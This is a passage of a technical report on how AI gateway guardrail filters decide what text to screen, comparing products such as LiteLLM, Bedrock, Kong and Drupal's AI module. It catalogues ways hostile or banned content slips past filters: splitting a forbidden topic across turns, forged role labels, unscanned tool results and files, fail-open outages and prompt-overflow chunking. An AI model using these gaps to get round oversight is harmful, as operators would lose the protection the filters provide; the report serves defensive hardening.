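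In an example from spacewander, the rules forbid one topic, and the user asks about it in two messages. The first hints at the topic, and the gateway refuses it. The second asks for information about the thing "mentioned earlier", without naming it. A filter that reads only the second message can't identify what the user is referring to, so it has no basis for blocking the message. The main model also receives the first message, so it can identify the topic.

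Deleting the refused message would solve the problem in that example, because the second message would refer to something missing from the model's input. It would not help if the first message were acceptable. Suppose the furniture shop's lawsuit is against a company that used to supply its oak. A customer asks where the oak comes from, and the assistant names the old supplier and the new one. The customer then asks, "Why did you stop working with the first one?" Neither customer message mentions the lawsuit. The shop has no reason to block a question about oak, and the second question could just as easily be about a company that had closed down.

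Here the filter has screened both of the customer's messages, nobody has altered the history, and the application has no blocked message to delete. In the notation, the first question u₁ and the second question u₂ both pass:

s(u₁) < t and s(u₂) < t

These two scores don't show how the filter would have scored the whole conversation. A guard model that received all of it could at least connect "the first one" with the supplier, though it might still make the wrong decision.

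Reading only the last user message hardly affects the rule against phone numbers, because a message like "call me on the number I gave you" contains no number. If the gateway masked the number earlier and the application saved the masked version, the model doesn't have it either. The rule can miss a number that a customer splits across two messages, because neither half matches the pattern. A rule against a topic is affected much more, because the topic of a message often depends on what came before. Databricks' judge receives only the last user message, so it is at a disadvantage with topic rules.

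The lack of context can also cause false blocks. The developer documentation for Drupal, a website system with its own AI filters, describes a filter that uses a language model to check whether a message is about an allowed topic and can block it if it isn't. If the furniture shop used such a filter and allowed only furniture and deliveries, a customer who answered the assistant's question with "Yes, the darker one" might get a refusal, because the topic isn't clear from the answer alone. The allow pattern in the APISIX example has the same weakness. Under the default settings, a user who gave the price in one message and asked "Is that fair?" in the next would get a 400 error.

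The post by spacewander explains the weakness but doesn't measure how often attackers use it or how often main models comply. The weakness is clear without those figures, since a filter can't resolve a reference to text it doesn't have, but they would help an operator decide how much to spend on fixing it.

### A report about Drupal's filters

Drupal is an open-source system for building websites, and its AI module lets a site send chat requests to language models. The module's filters run in the website's own software instead of on a separate server, but they do the same job as a gateway's filters. In the bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, abhisekmazumdar identified two filters that receive the full chat history but read only the last message. RegexpGuardrail is a pattern list, and RestrictToTopic is the topic filter that uses a language model as its judge.

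In the report's two-turn example, the user first asks for something the filter would normally catch, then sends a follow-up that is harmless by itself. The filter reads only the follow-up and passes the request, even though the whole conversation may break the site's rules.

The example leaves out a step, because the filter would have read the first turn when the user sent it. The forbidden text may have reached the model because the site kept the first turn after the filter blocked it, or because the client sent both turns together. According to Drupal's *Guardrails Overview*, when a filter stops a request, the module skips the model call and gives the user a stop message instead of an answer. Whether the blocked turn is sent again with the next request therefore depends on what the site's chat program saves.

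The overview also says that a filter can rewrite a request before the model receives it, but only by replacing the text of the last message. A custom filter that masks phone numbers this way would have the masking problem described above, unless the chat program saved the rewritten message.

The report proposed either a new filter that checks every user message individually or a setting on the existing filters, perhaps called "Scan all user messages", that site owners could turn on but that would be off by default. Either would catch a banned phone number in an earlier user message. Checking messages individually would still miss the customer who asks why the shop stopped working with "the first one", because each of that customer's messages is harmless on its own. A filter limited to user messages would also skip tool results and any assistant messages that the client had invented.

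Drupal now lists the report among the bugs fixed in versions 1.3.10 and 1.4.5 of the AI module. The DropTimes' *Drupal AI 1.4.0 Release Adds Extensibility Tools, Guardrails, and VBO Support* dates from June 2026, and the module had reached version 1.4.9 by 19 September, so sites that have not updated since early summer probably still have the bug.

It is less clear what the fix changed. The release notes give only the title of the report. In August, the overview still described RegexpGuardrail as a check on the last chat message. Drupal's *Regexp Guardrail* listed only two settings in June, the pattern and the message users see when it matches, though that page may be older than the fix. Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail* describes a newer filter that sends user messages to a provider's moderation service and has a setting called "Scan all user messages". If the two older filters received the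 same setting and it is off by default, as the report suggested, updating the module won't change what they read until the site owner turns it on. An owner can check by sending a test conversation with a banned word in an earlier user message and a harmless last message.

Updating also won't fix filters that site developers have written themselves. The sample filter in Drupal's developer documentation refuses messages of more than 500 words, and it selects the last message in the same way as the two filters in the report. That makes sense for limiting the length of a new message, but a developer who adapts the sample to filter phone numbers or banned topics would have to change that part of the code, or the new filter would ignore earlier messages too.

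## Why do gateways read less than they forward?

Operators often have a filter read only part of a request, for good reasons. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to use the gateway with filters from Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. By default, LiteLLM sends these filters the whole conversation, but an experimental setting, `experimental_use_latest_role_message_only`, makes it send only the newest user message. LiteLLM says this prevents unintended blocks on older system and developer messages and makes checks faster and cheaper. The company is still deciding whether to make the setting the default.

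Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building applications in which models use tools, has a similar setting called `guardLatestUserMessage`. It is also off by default, and the documentation recommends it for better performance and lower costs in long conversations.

### How much more text does a full check read?

A filter that reads the whole history reads the first message again on every turn. Suppose a customer sends the furniture shop 20 messages of 200 tokens each. Counting only the customer's messages, the filter reads 200 tokens on the first turn, 400 on the second and 4,000 on the twentieth, which adds up to 42,000. A filter that reads only the newest message reads 200 tokens per turn, or 4,000 in total. For n messages of L tokens each, the totals are:

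all user messages = L × n(n + 1)/2

newest message only = L × n

The first total is (n + 1)/2 times the second, or 10.5 times for 20 messages. The gap is wider if the filter also reads the system prompt and the model's answers. With a system prompt of S tokens and answers of A tokens each, the total for the whole conversation is:

S × n + L × n(n + 1)/2 + A × n(n − 1)/2

The last column below assumes a system prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of 300.

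| User messages | Newest message only | All user messages | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 42,000 | 119,000 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 164,000 | 438,000 |

The main model also receives the whole conversation on every turn, so in the 20-message example it reads the same 119,000 tokens. The added cost of a full check therefore depends on the filter's price. If the filter costs a tenth as much per token as the main model's input, a full check adds 10% to the cost of that input, and checking only the newest message adds about 0.3%. If the shop also uses its main model as the judge, at the same price, a full check doubles the input cost.

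Reading less text saves a lot with an expensive judge but almost nothing with a pattern list. Amazon charges for Bedrock's filters by the amount of text, so operators who use them have a reason to send less.

Reading less also shortens the delay, but some of the delay doesn't depend on the length of the text. A sample response in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* shows 240 milliseconds of filter processing for a check of only 39 characters.

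### How one false block can end a conversation

Suppose the shop's filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and each message is an independent risk. If p is that rate, the chance of at least one false block in n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 20 messages, this is about 18% whether the filter reads the whole history or only the newest message, as long as it judges each message separately and always gives the same text the same verdict. The two approaches differ only after the first false block.

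If the shop's application keeps the flagged message in the conversation, a filter that reads everything will find it again on every later turn. The customer might write "Sorry, I only wanted to know about delivery" and get the same refusal, because the old message is still there. The customer has to start a new conversation and explain the order again, probably without knowing what went wrong. A filter that reads only the newest message would have refused one message and let the conversation continue.

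If the filter wrongly flags a harmless message with probability p = 1% and the gateway checks only the newest message, a 20-message conversation has an average of 20 × 1%, or 0.2, false blocks. If the gateway checks the full history and flagged messages stay in it, turn k fails when the filter has flagged any of the first k messages. The average is then the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all 20 turns, or about 1.97. In 1,000 such conversations, the full check would refuse about 1,970 harmless requests instead of 200, if every customer kept trying to the end.

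The 18% is probably too high because it assumes that false blocks are independent. They tend to come from particular subjects, so a customer whose move depends on a lawsuit against his landlord might trigger the shop's filter several times while most customers never do. With the same 1% average, the share of conversations with at least one false block could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

A language model used as a judge may also block text that it has already passed. In the extreme case, it judges each message separately and makes a fresh decision every time. Rechecking the whole history as each message is added to the 20-message conversation then takes 210 decisions, and with a 1% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false block is 88%. Judges don't usually work this way, since they can read a conversation as a single text, but each repeated check still adds some risk of blocking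 something harmless.

System prompts cause more trouble than old user messages because they are part of every conversation. The furniture shop's system prompt tells the assistant not to discuss the lawsuit. If the shop bans the word "lawsuit" with a pattern list applied to messages from all roles, the filter will find the word in m₁ and refuse every customer's first message.

An operator can fix this by excluding only the system prompt with LiteLLM's `skip_system_message_in_guardrail` setting. But on the route for Anthropic's message format, that setting doesn't cover system messages inside the message list. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends such messages, and LiteLLM recommends the latest-message setting for it and similar clients.

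That setting stops the unwanted blocks, but the filter no longer reads the user's earlier messages or any system messages that a client has invented. LiteLLM also has optional checks on tool calls and tool descriptions, but it won't load a Bedrock filter that combines either check with the latest-message setting.

### Replacing a blocked message

Strands Agents keeps a conversation going in another way, by automatically overwriting a user's message in the stored conversation when a Bedrock filter blocks it. According to the toolkit's guide to guardrails, this keeps follow-up questions from being blocked for the same reason. Developers can change the replacement text or turn the feature off. The toolkit can also overwrite the model's blocked answers, but this is off by default.

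Later requests contain the replacement text, so a filter that reads the whole conversation has nothing to flag. In the 20-message example, the average number of false blocks falls from 1.97 to 0.2, the same as for a filter that reads only the newest message. The main model never receives the blocked text either. If the message was a real violation, such as a phone number the shop had banned, this is safer than leaving it in the history, where a narrower filter won't read it.

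Overwriting a message that was blocked by mistake makes the customer retype any details it contained, such as the size and colour of the table, because the model no longer has them. A filter that reads only the newest message would let the model see those details on the next turn.

Keeping conversations going is therefore a weak reason to read less if the gateway's operator also controls the application. It is a stronger reason for a gateway that serves many applications, because the gateway can't make each of them delete or overwrite a blocked message. There are also other ways to reduce cost. For example, LiteLLM can scan only the text that is new in a session.

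Reading only the newest message also requires trusting the history. Pydantic documents this for its toolkit, Pydantic AI, whose input filter checks only the user's new prompt and accepts the supplied history as the caller's own. Developers who receive history from an untrusted client have to load it through a separate component.

### How Amazon's guardContent works

Converse is Amazon's interface for chatting with the models on Bedrock. When an application attaches a filter to a Converse request, the filter by default reads all the ordinary text in the user and assistant messages. A developer can limit the filter to part of that text by placing that part in a `guardContent` block.

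AWS suggests two uses for these blocks. The first is to check only the newest message. In its example, a user asks for two pop songs, the assistant names them, and the user then asks for two heavy metal songs. Only the last request is in a guardContent block, so the filter checks only that. The second is to exclude text the application added from the check. In the example for this use, one user message contains an instruction to answer only with a list of songs and a request for heavy metal. The developer marks the request, and the filter skips the instruction.

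If any message contains a guardContent block, the filter skips all unmarked text in every message. The filter reads the system prompt only if the developer marks part of it, and marking it doesn't affect what the filter reads in the messages.

| Where the developer uses guardContent | What the filter reads in the system prompt | What the filter reads in the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing | All ordinary text |
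| System prompt only | The marked text | All ordinary text |
| Messages only | Nothing | The marked text |
| Both | The marked text | The marked text |

A developer can easily reduce the filter's coverage by mistake. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant also summarises product reviews, which the application pastes into a user message. A developer who worries about hidden instructions puts the review in a guardContent block so that the filter checks it. The filter was already checking the review, and adding the block makes it stop checking what the customer types.

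The markers are also part of the request, so a client that writes its own message list controls where they go. An operator who doesn't trust the client needs a gateway that removes the client's markers and adds its own.

AWS describes an exception for word filters, which block words from a fixed list. Its example uses a contextual grounding check, which tests whether an answer agrees with a reference text. One guardContent block contains the reference text, two sentences about London and Tokyo, and another contains the user's question about the capital of Japan. An unmarked sentence between the two blocks contains the word "background". If the operator has banned that word, the filter still checks the sentence.

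This conflicts with AWS's warning that the filter skips unmarked content "entirely". AWS explains that what the filter reads depends on which checks it uses. Both blocks in the example have labels for the grounding check, so it is unclear whether a word filter also reads the unmarked text around an ordinary block. If it does, the furniture shop's filter could catch the word "lawsuit" in an old message but miss a description of the lawsuit that doesn't use that word.

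An operator can test this by putting a banned word outside the marked text. Bedrock's trace, an optional record of the filter's actions, also shows how many of the total characters the filter covered. In AWS's sample response, it covered 39 of 72. That fits the second song example, where the marked request has 39 characters and the unmarked instruction has 33.

Strands Agents builds its latest-message setting on guardContent. It marks the content of the last user message that contains text or an image, even if tool results come after it. In the furniture shop's second request, which ends with the result from the stock database, it would mark the customer's question, m₂. The filter would then skip the other text, though it might still check that text for banned words.

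### What products read by default

LiteLLM and Strands Agents leave it to the operator or developer to narrow the check. TrueFoundry, a gateway that connects to other companies' filters, does the same. Those filters evaluate all messages unless the request includes a header that limits the check to the most recent one. TrueFoundry recommends the narrower check for better performance when only the latest message needs validation.

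Other products read less by default. Portkey, a gateway now sold as Prisma AIRS AI Gateway, evaluates the last message in the request. Apigee, Google's gateway, can send text to Model Armor, Google's filter service. The default in Google Cloud's *SanitizeUserPrompt policy* selects the last part of the last entry in the conversation. This may be less than one message, because a message in Google's format can have several parts. If the shop's application sent a customer's phone number followed by their question as two parts of one message, the filter would read only the question.

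Kong has two filters with different defaults. Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy* describes a filter that checks every user message against a list of patterns, with an option to check only the last one. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes a filter that uses an embedding model, which turns text into numbers, to compare the meaning of a request with lists of allowed and banned prompts. By default, it reads only the latest user message. This may be because a long conversation covers several subjects and, taken as a whole, doesn't closely resemble any one banned prompt.

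The filter in Coralogix's *Guard API* is a library that an application calls directly. The application supplies the whole conversation, but to check a prompt, the filter judges the latest user message. It could use the earlier messages to interpret a phrase like "the first one" without blocking the conversation again for something the customer said ten turns ago. An operator would have to test how well it does this.

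WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* describes a gateway filter that reads the whole request as one string unless the operator gives it the path to a specific field. By default, the filter therefore reads the system prompt too, which can cause false blocks. But WSO2's sample configurations give the path to the first message. In the furniture shop's request, that is the shop's own system prompt, so the filter would read nothing from the customer. WSO2's test requests contain only one message, so an operator who ran them wouldn't notice the problem.

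| Product | What the filter reads by default | Other options | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM with Bedrock | Text of all messages, including tool results | Newest user message only | 1 December 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Converse (AWS) | Ordinary text in all messages, but not the system prompt | Text in guardContent blocks | 8 November 2026 |
| Strands Agents with Bedrock | Same as Amazon Bedrock | Latest user message with text or an image | 25 August 2026 |
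| TrueFoundry | All messages | Most recent message only | 7 November 2025 |
| Kong, pattern list | All user messages | Last user message only | 30 November 2026 |
| Kong, comparison by meaning | Latest user message | Earlier messages, other roles | 30 November 2026 |
| Coralogix, prompt check | Latest user message, with the conversation supplied as context | A separate check on the latest answer | 15 June 2026 |
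| WSO2 with Bedrock | The whole request | Any one field; the samples select the first message | 25 June 2026 |
| Apigee with Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Last part of the last entry | Any text field that the operator selects | 30 June 2026 |
| Portkey | Last message | None listed | 28 October 2026 |

Six of the ten filters read more than one message by default. The other four evaluate no more than the latest message, as do the Databricks judge and the APISIX filter. Defaults can change between versions, and the TrueFoundry entry is about a year older than most of the others, so operators should check the defaults in the version they run.

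They should also test the settings, because the documentation can be confusing. As of September 2025, Kong's *Configuration* described the pattern list's `allow_all_conversation_history` setting as off by default and said that turning it on makes the filter ignore earlier messages, the opposite of what the name suggests. But Kong's *Changelog* says the old fault, in which the filter picked the first user message instead of the last, occurred when the setting was off. This implies that "off" means reading a single message. The two-message test suggested for Drupal's filters would show which description is correct.

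According to Portkey, its filters run alongside the model call by default and only log their results. To stop a request before it reaches the model, an operator has to make the filter run first and turn on the option to deny requests that fail it.

Gateways also differ in who can change the scope of the check. The operator controls LiteLLM's latest-message setting through the gateway's configuration. TrueFoundry's header comes with each request, so whoever writes the client can choose the narrower check. That is convenient if a company's own developers write all the clients and know which conversations need a full check. If outsiders can call the gateway directly, the operator should set the header on the server and discard any value the client sends.

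## What else can reach the model unread?

A filter that reads every message can still miss part of what the main model receives. Requests often include files and tool descriptions, which many filters skip. A filter can also miss text when it fails to recognise a request's format, loses contact with an outside service, or gets more text than it can read at once.

### Tool text and system prompts

When a model uses tools, the application sends it a definition of each one, describing what the tool does and what arguments it needs. In the furniture shop's conversation, m₃ contains the model's arguments for the stock lookup and m₄ contains the result, but the definition is in a separate field of the request, outside the six messages. The forwarded text therefore includes more than M, and a filter that reads all of M still won't read the definition.

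AWS lists the fields that a Bedrock filter evaluates when an application attaches it to a Converse request.

| Text | Does the filter evaluate it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text in prompts and answers | Yes |
| System prompt | Only the part marked with guardContent |
| Tool results | No |
| Tool definitions | No |
| Tool arguments written by the model | No |

This applies to every type of check, including those for prompt attacks and private data. The filter would therefore miss an injection in m₄ even with prompt-attack detection turned on. If the model looked up an old order and the database returned a phone number, the number would reach the provider.

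The same Bedrock filter does read tool results when a request goes through LiteLLM, which uses a different Amazon interface. LiteLLM has also offered its optional checks on tool arguments and tool descriptions since version 1.112.0. It decodes the arguments first, so that escaped characters can't hide text, and refuses arguments nested too deeply to scan. Checking descriptions takes one extra Bedrock call per tool, so 30 tools add 30 calls to each request. That is a lot for definitions the shop wrote itself, but more reasonable for tools from outsiders, such as the weather tool with an injection in its description.

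A Cisco filter inspects results only from tools the operator has listed as sensitive. If the shop listed its refund tool but not its stock lookup, the filter would skip m₄.

System prompts can also go unread on a gateway that checks all messages by default. According to TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, the gateway removes system prompts before sending text to any filter except CrowdStrike's. This prevents the false blocks that a system prompt can cause, but it relies on the role label, which a client can choose if it writes its own message list. One of LiteLLM's Bedrock modes avoids this problem by checking all input as user text, whatever its label.

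### Attachments and uploaded files

A customer might send the furniture shop a photo of a scratched table leg with a phone number visible on the delivery label. LiteLLM's Bedrock filter can check PNG and JPEG images of up to 4 MB, as well as text documents. It can't check PDFs, audio, video, GIFs, or images sent as a link or file ID rather than in the request itself.

LiteLLM rejects a request with an attachment it can't check and returns an HTTP 400 error that names the attachment's type. An operator can let these attachments through with the `skip_unscannable_attachments` setting. The filter still reads a PDF's title and file name, but the main model may receive pages that no filter has read. A shop whose customers send PDF receipts must either reject them all or accept them unread, unless it extracts the text first.

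A filter in the gateway can't read a file sent as a link or ID, because the gateway has only the reference and the provider fetches the file. LiteLLM also blocks these files by default when it uses Google's Model Armor, but the same setting can let them through. Google Cloud says that Model Armor skips files larger than 4 MB. LiteLLM refuses skipped files, but a gateway that blocks only when the filter reports a violation would forward them.

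According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX, another gateway from API7, runs no filter on its routes for uploading and downloading files, whatever the operator has configured. A keyword filter that would refuse a sentence in a chat message has no effect on the same sentence in an uploaded file. The usage log only leaves the filter fields empty, which an operator could easily mistake for a clean result. API7 advises companies to screen files before they reach the gateway.

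Encrypted text can also pass through a gateway unread. Some models return a summary of their reasoning with an encrypted copy, and the client sends both back on the next turn. AISIX can mask a phone number in the summary, but it forwards the encrypted copy unchanged, so the number is still in the request. The provider has probably received the number already, because it produced the encrypted copy.

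### Formats and routes the filter doesn't cover

A filter has to find the prompt before it can check it, and providers put the prompt in different places in the request. The APISIX pattern filter's `fail_mode` setting controls what happens to requests whose format it doesn't recognise. According to Apache APISIX, the default is `skip`, which lets the request pass unchecked. `warn` also lets it pass but logs a warning, and `error` rejects it. API7 cautions that none of these outcomes means the prompt passed the check.

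An operator can attach the filter to a caller's account, and that caller may also send ordinary web traffic with no prompt in it. Rejecting everything unfamiliar by default would break that traffic. On a route that carries only chat requests, `error` is safer.

Filters can also miss text in formats they are supposed to support. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the change log for a filter that connects Kong's gateway to Google's service, reports that several of the company's filters failed to extract the prompt from requests that used OpenAI's `input_text` label. Tests in another format wouldn't have revealed the fault, which Kong fixed in August 2026 for versions 3.14 and 3.15. It is unclear from the change log whether the gateway forwarded or refused those requests, but the filters couldn't have detected an attack in text they hadn't extracted.

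An earlier fault could make Kong's gateway miss violations that Google's filter, Model Armor, had found. Model Armor's check for private data reports its results in a different structure from its other checks, and Kong's plugin didn't handle that structure correctly. Kong released the plugin on 1 October 2025 and fixed the fault on 18 December. Since April 2026, the plugin has by default blocked Model Armor filters that it doesn't recognise.

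A request with the wrong language label could also go unchecked. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* explain that Model Armor used to compare the language named in a request with the one it detected, and skip checking the request if they differed. Since 27 February 2026, it has used the named language without detecting the language itself.

A request can also avoid a filter by reaching the model under a different name. In AISIX, an operator can attach a filter to a model and add that model to a group from which the gateway chooses. Requests addressed to the group don't go through the filters attached to its members. If the shop put its main model in a group to have a backup, it would have to attach the phone number filter to the group too, or to the whole environment.

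### When the filter is down

Many filters depend on an outside service, which may be slow or unavailable. When it is, a gateway either fails open, letting the request through unfiltered, or fails closed, refusing the request.

In November 2025, TrueFoundry's documentation described only the first behaviour, in which errors in a filter service did not block requests by default. By November 2026, it listed three settings.

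| Setting | If the filter finds a violation | If the filter has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry recommends starting with Audit, moving to Enforce But Ignore On Error, and using Enforce where strict compliance matters. It calls the second setting "the safest default" because the application keeps running if the filter service goes down. However, that setting would be the wrong choice for the furniture shop's ban on sending phone numbers to the provider.

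Other gateways fail closed by default. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a filter that returns an HTTP 503 error if Bedrock doesn't respond, unless the operator turns on its Fail Open option. AISIX used to fail open when a filter's configuration file didn't specify a behaviour, but API7 changed that default in version 0.11.0.

Upgrading AISIX can also make some filters less strict. Older versions ignored the `fail_open` setting on keyword and private-data filters, because these run inside the gateway and don't depend on an outside service that could fail. Newer versions also apply the setting to requests the gateway can't read. If an operator turned on `fail_open` for a keyword filter while it had no effect, the gateway will start letting unreadable requests through after the upgrade.

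A short outage has little effect on a filter's average pass rate. If the filter passes a share p of attacks when it works and is down for a share d of the time, a gateway that fails open passes:

P(pass) = d + (1 − d)p

The shop's filter passes 10% of attacks. If it fails open and is down 1% of the time, the total rises to 10.9%. But that 1% is about seven hours a month when every attack reaches the main model, and a program that keeps sending attempts will eventually hit an outage. If the filter fails closed instead, the shop's assistant would refuse every customer during those seven hours.

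A request can also reach the model unread when its check times out. MuleSoft waits five seconds for Bedrock by default, but its sample configuration for high availability waits three seconds and fails open. With that setup, any request whose check takes longer than three seconds goes through unread, even if Bedrock is working normally. Shortening the timeout therefore weakens the filter on a gateway that fails open and causes more refusals on one that fails closed.

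The shop can set a different policy for each of its two rules. A pattern list for phone numbers can run inside the gateway, so it can fail closed without causing many refusals. A judge that looks for talk of the lawsuit needs a model call. If that call fails, the shop might let a few questions through unchecked rather than close its support chat.

### Streamed answers

Many chat applications stream the answer, showing it to the reader while the model is still writing. A filter that needs the complete answer can't check it in time unless the gateway holds the text back.

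MuleSoft doesn't check streamed answers, and TrueFoundry filters answers only if the request turns streaming off. The client usually controls streaming with one field in the request, so whoever writes the client can decide whether the filter checks the answer. An operator who depends on that filter has to set the field at the gateway.

By default, Cisco's filter only records what it finds, but the operator can set it to block. It then checks the text as it arrives. The filter holds back the start of the answer until it has 1,024 bytes, searches it for forbidden patterns, and then releases it. After that, it searches again each time the text grows by at least 500 characters. Cisco uses only patterns at this stage because a language model is too slow to judge every piece. A description of the lawsuit that avoids the banned words could therefore reach the customer.

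Cisco's filter inspects the complete answer once the stream ends. The customer has already read it by then, so the check is mainly useful for the log. The check also relies on patterns by default. The filter does hold back tool calls until it has checked them. This makes sense because a tool call does its harm when it runs, and no customer is waiting to read it.

LiteLLM takes the opposite approach with Bedrock's filters. By default, it withholds the whole answer until the filter has checked it, then releases it all at once. The customer gets no benefit from streaming but doesn't see forbidden text that the filter catches. An operator can instead stream the answer and check it once at the end, which LiteLLM describes as "detect-and-log, not prevention".

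LiteLLM can also check during the stream, by default after every fifth chunk. Each check processes all the text so far, so the total amount processed grows as it does when a filter rereads a conversation on every turn. For an answer of 100 chunks, the 20 checks together process 10.5 times its length. The stream pauses for each check unless the operator runs the checks in the background, which may let some forbidden text reach the customer before the stream stops.

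| Gateway | Check on a streamed answer | Can the reader see text before any check? |
|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft | None | Yes |
| TrueFoundry | None | Yes |
| Cisco, set to block | Patterns during the stream, then the complete answer | The first part is held, but later text can appear between checks |
| LiteLLM with Bedrock, default | The complete answer before release | No |
| AISIX, set to block | The complete answer or sections of it before release | Only text the filter can't read or doesn't cover |

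The last row has an exception because AISIX doesn't extract text from every type of data a provider might send. On two routes, it forwards data that it can parse but whose type it doesn't recognise. It also doesn't check the model's reasoning, so a client that displays the reasoning could show the customer something the filter would have blocked in the answer. By default, AISIX refuses a streamed answer that is too large for its buffer, but an operator can configure it to release the text unchecked.

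### Texts too long for the guard model

Guard models are usually much smaller than main models, and many can read only a short text at a time. Meta gives a limit of 512 tokens for Prompt Guard, or about 2,000 characters of English. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with GPT-5.1, a main model that accepts 400,000 tokens. Prompt Guard would need more than 780 readings to cover a prompt that long.

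The simplest way to handle a text longer than a guard model's input limit is to cut it off at the limit. Suppose a customer pastes a long email thread into the shop's chat, with a phone number near the end. A guard model that reads only the first 512 tokens gives the same score with or without the number, however good the model is.

Meta recommends splitting a long prompt into segments and scanning them in parallel. The gateway then needs a way to combine the scores, and a common method is to use the highest. If the pieces are c₁ to cₖ, the text passes when:

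max(s(c₁), ..., s(cₖ)) < t

So every piece has to score below the threshold. The method works well when the forbidden part fits in one piece, as a phone number usually does. If a cut splits the number, both halves may fail to match, but the gateway can prevent this by overlapping the pieces. With an overlap of 50 tokens, any phrase shorter than that appears whole in at least one piece.

Overlap doesn't help when the relevant parts are far apart. Suppose a customer sends the shop a six-page letter that names the old oak supplier on the first page and asks on the last whether "they" ever got their money. The guard model scores the last page without the supplier's name, just as a filter that reads messages one at a time scores each message without the earlier ones. Combining the scores differently won't recover the connection, because none of the scores contains it. The main model can make the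 connection because it receives all six pages.

Zhou and colleagues found that attacks could use this difference to get requests past several guard models that had caught the same requests in short prompts, and that main models could still understand the requests.

Reading a text in pieces also increases false blocks. A 20,000-token text splits into 40 pieces without overlap. If the guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, the chance of refusing a harmless text is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. To reduce that to 1%, the guard model could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 4,000. Raising the threshold would reduce false blocks, but the guard model would miss more attacks.

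A guard model that can read more text at once reduces both problems. Google Cloud raised the limit for Model Armor's prompt injection check from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 that July and 65,536 in August 2026. The six-page letter would easily fit within the current limit, although the filter may still misclassify it.

According to Google Cloud, Model Armor still reports a match if it finds one in a text over the length limit. If it finds none, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND` to show that it didn't complete the check. A gateway that blocks only on a match would let the text through, so the operator needs a rule for skipped checks as well as for outages. Model Armor also scans only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt or answer, and a long product catalogue could contain more.

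When a filter service limits request size, TrueFoundry splits longer text into chunks, so its filters can also miss meaning that spans several chunks.

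## Does reading the whole conversation solve the problem?

A filter that reads the whole conversation has the information it needs to catch violations that depend on earlier messages. Whether it does depends on how the gateway presents the conversation and how accurately the guard model classifies it. Guard models vary widely in accuracy on this task, and extra text makes some of them less accurate.

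### Three ways to read a conversation

Suppose the former oak supplier in the furniture shop's lawsuit is called Harlow Timber. The guard model's policy names the company and bans any discussion of the dispute. A customer asks who used to supply the oak, and the assistant says Harlow Timber did until March. The customer asks whether the new oak looks different, and the assistant says it is slightly lighter. In the third turn, the customer asks, "How much are you asking them to pay back?"

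The simplest design scores each message separately and blocks the request if any score reaches the threshold, as a gateway can with the pieces of a long text. This design catches a phone number in any message but would probably let the customer's third question through, because no message from the customer or the assistant mentions the dispute.

Scoring messages separately also ignores their order. Suppose the assistant offers to book a delivery and later offers to say more about the old supplier. The customer answers "Yes, please" to one offer and "No, thanks" to the other. Swapping the answers changes which offer the customer accepted, but the filter scores the same messages and returns the same result.

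A second design joins all the messages into one text and scores that, so the guard model can connect "them" with Harlow Timber. But if the gateway drops the role labels when it joins the messages, the guard model can't reliably tell who wrote what, such as whether "Harlow Timber still owes the shop money" is a leak from the assistant or a rumour from the customer.

The third design gives the guard model the messages in order with their roles. This helps when the conversation has moved on from a forbidden question. Suppose the customer had asked about the lawsuit in the second turn, the assistant had declined to discuss it, and the customer had then asked about Saturday delivery. The guard model can detect from the roles and order that the assistant has already declined to answer the forbidden question.

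| Conversation | Each message alone | Joined text without roles | Messages with roles and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number in the first message | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The three-turn conversation about Harlow Timber | Probably missed | Can be caught | Can be caught |
| A refused question about the lawsuit, then one about delivery | False block | Probably a false block | Can pass |

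"Can" means only that the guard model has enough information to reach the right verdict. The third design also depends on accurate role labels, because if the client writes the message list, it can fabricate the assistant's refusal too.

### What does the gateway ask the guard model to judge?

A guard model can receive a whole conversation but be instructed to judge only one message in it. The tests in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used the standard Llama Guard instructions, which have a section for the conversation and then ask for a safety assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" user message.

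In the Harlow Timber example, a guard model could follow that instruction in two ways. It could judge only the words of the last question and find nothing wrong, or it could use the earlier messages to work out who "them" is. The inspected text is the same in both cases, so an operator who checks only what the gateway sends to the guard model won't find the problem.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, adapted the instructions for Llama Guard 3 to remove this ambiguity. The guard model still classifies the last message, but it must consider how the user's requests have changed and what they are leading to. A message counts as unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harmful content, even if the message looks harmless by itself.

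Asking whether the last message is a violation in context can keep one false block from ending a conversation. If the gateway instead asked whether the conversation contains any violation, it would get the same answer on every turn after a customer mentioned the lawsuit. But checking only the last message can miss a violation in an earlier one. For example, an employee could submit an invented conversation that starts with a customer's phone number and ends with "Thanks, that's all". The last message is harmless in any context, so the gateway still needs to check the earlier messages for phone numbers.

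*THRD* (2026) describes a defence with two checks. The first reads the conversation in order and judges whether the user's requests are building toward a harmful goal, for example because the topics have become steadily more sensitive. The second checks the model's answer. The paper's reason for the second check is that language models are better at recognising harmful text than at avoiding it when they write. An answer that reveals a little too much can show where the conversation is going even if it doesn't break a rule.

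### How well do guard models follow a conversation?

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares guard models that receive full transcripts. It measures their performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect guard model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

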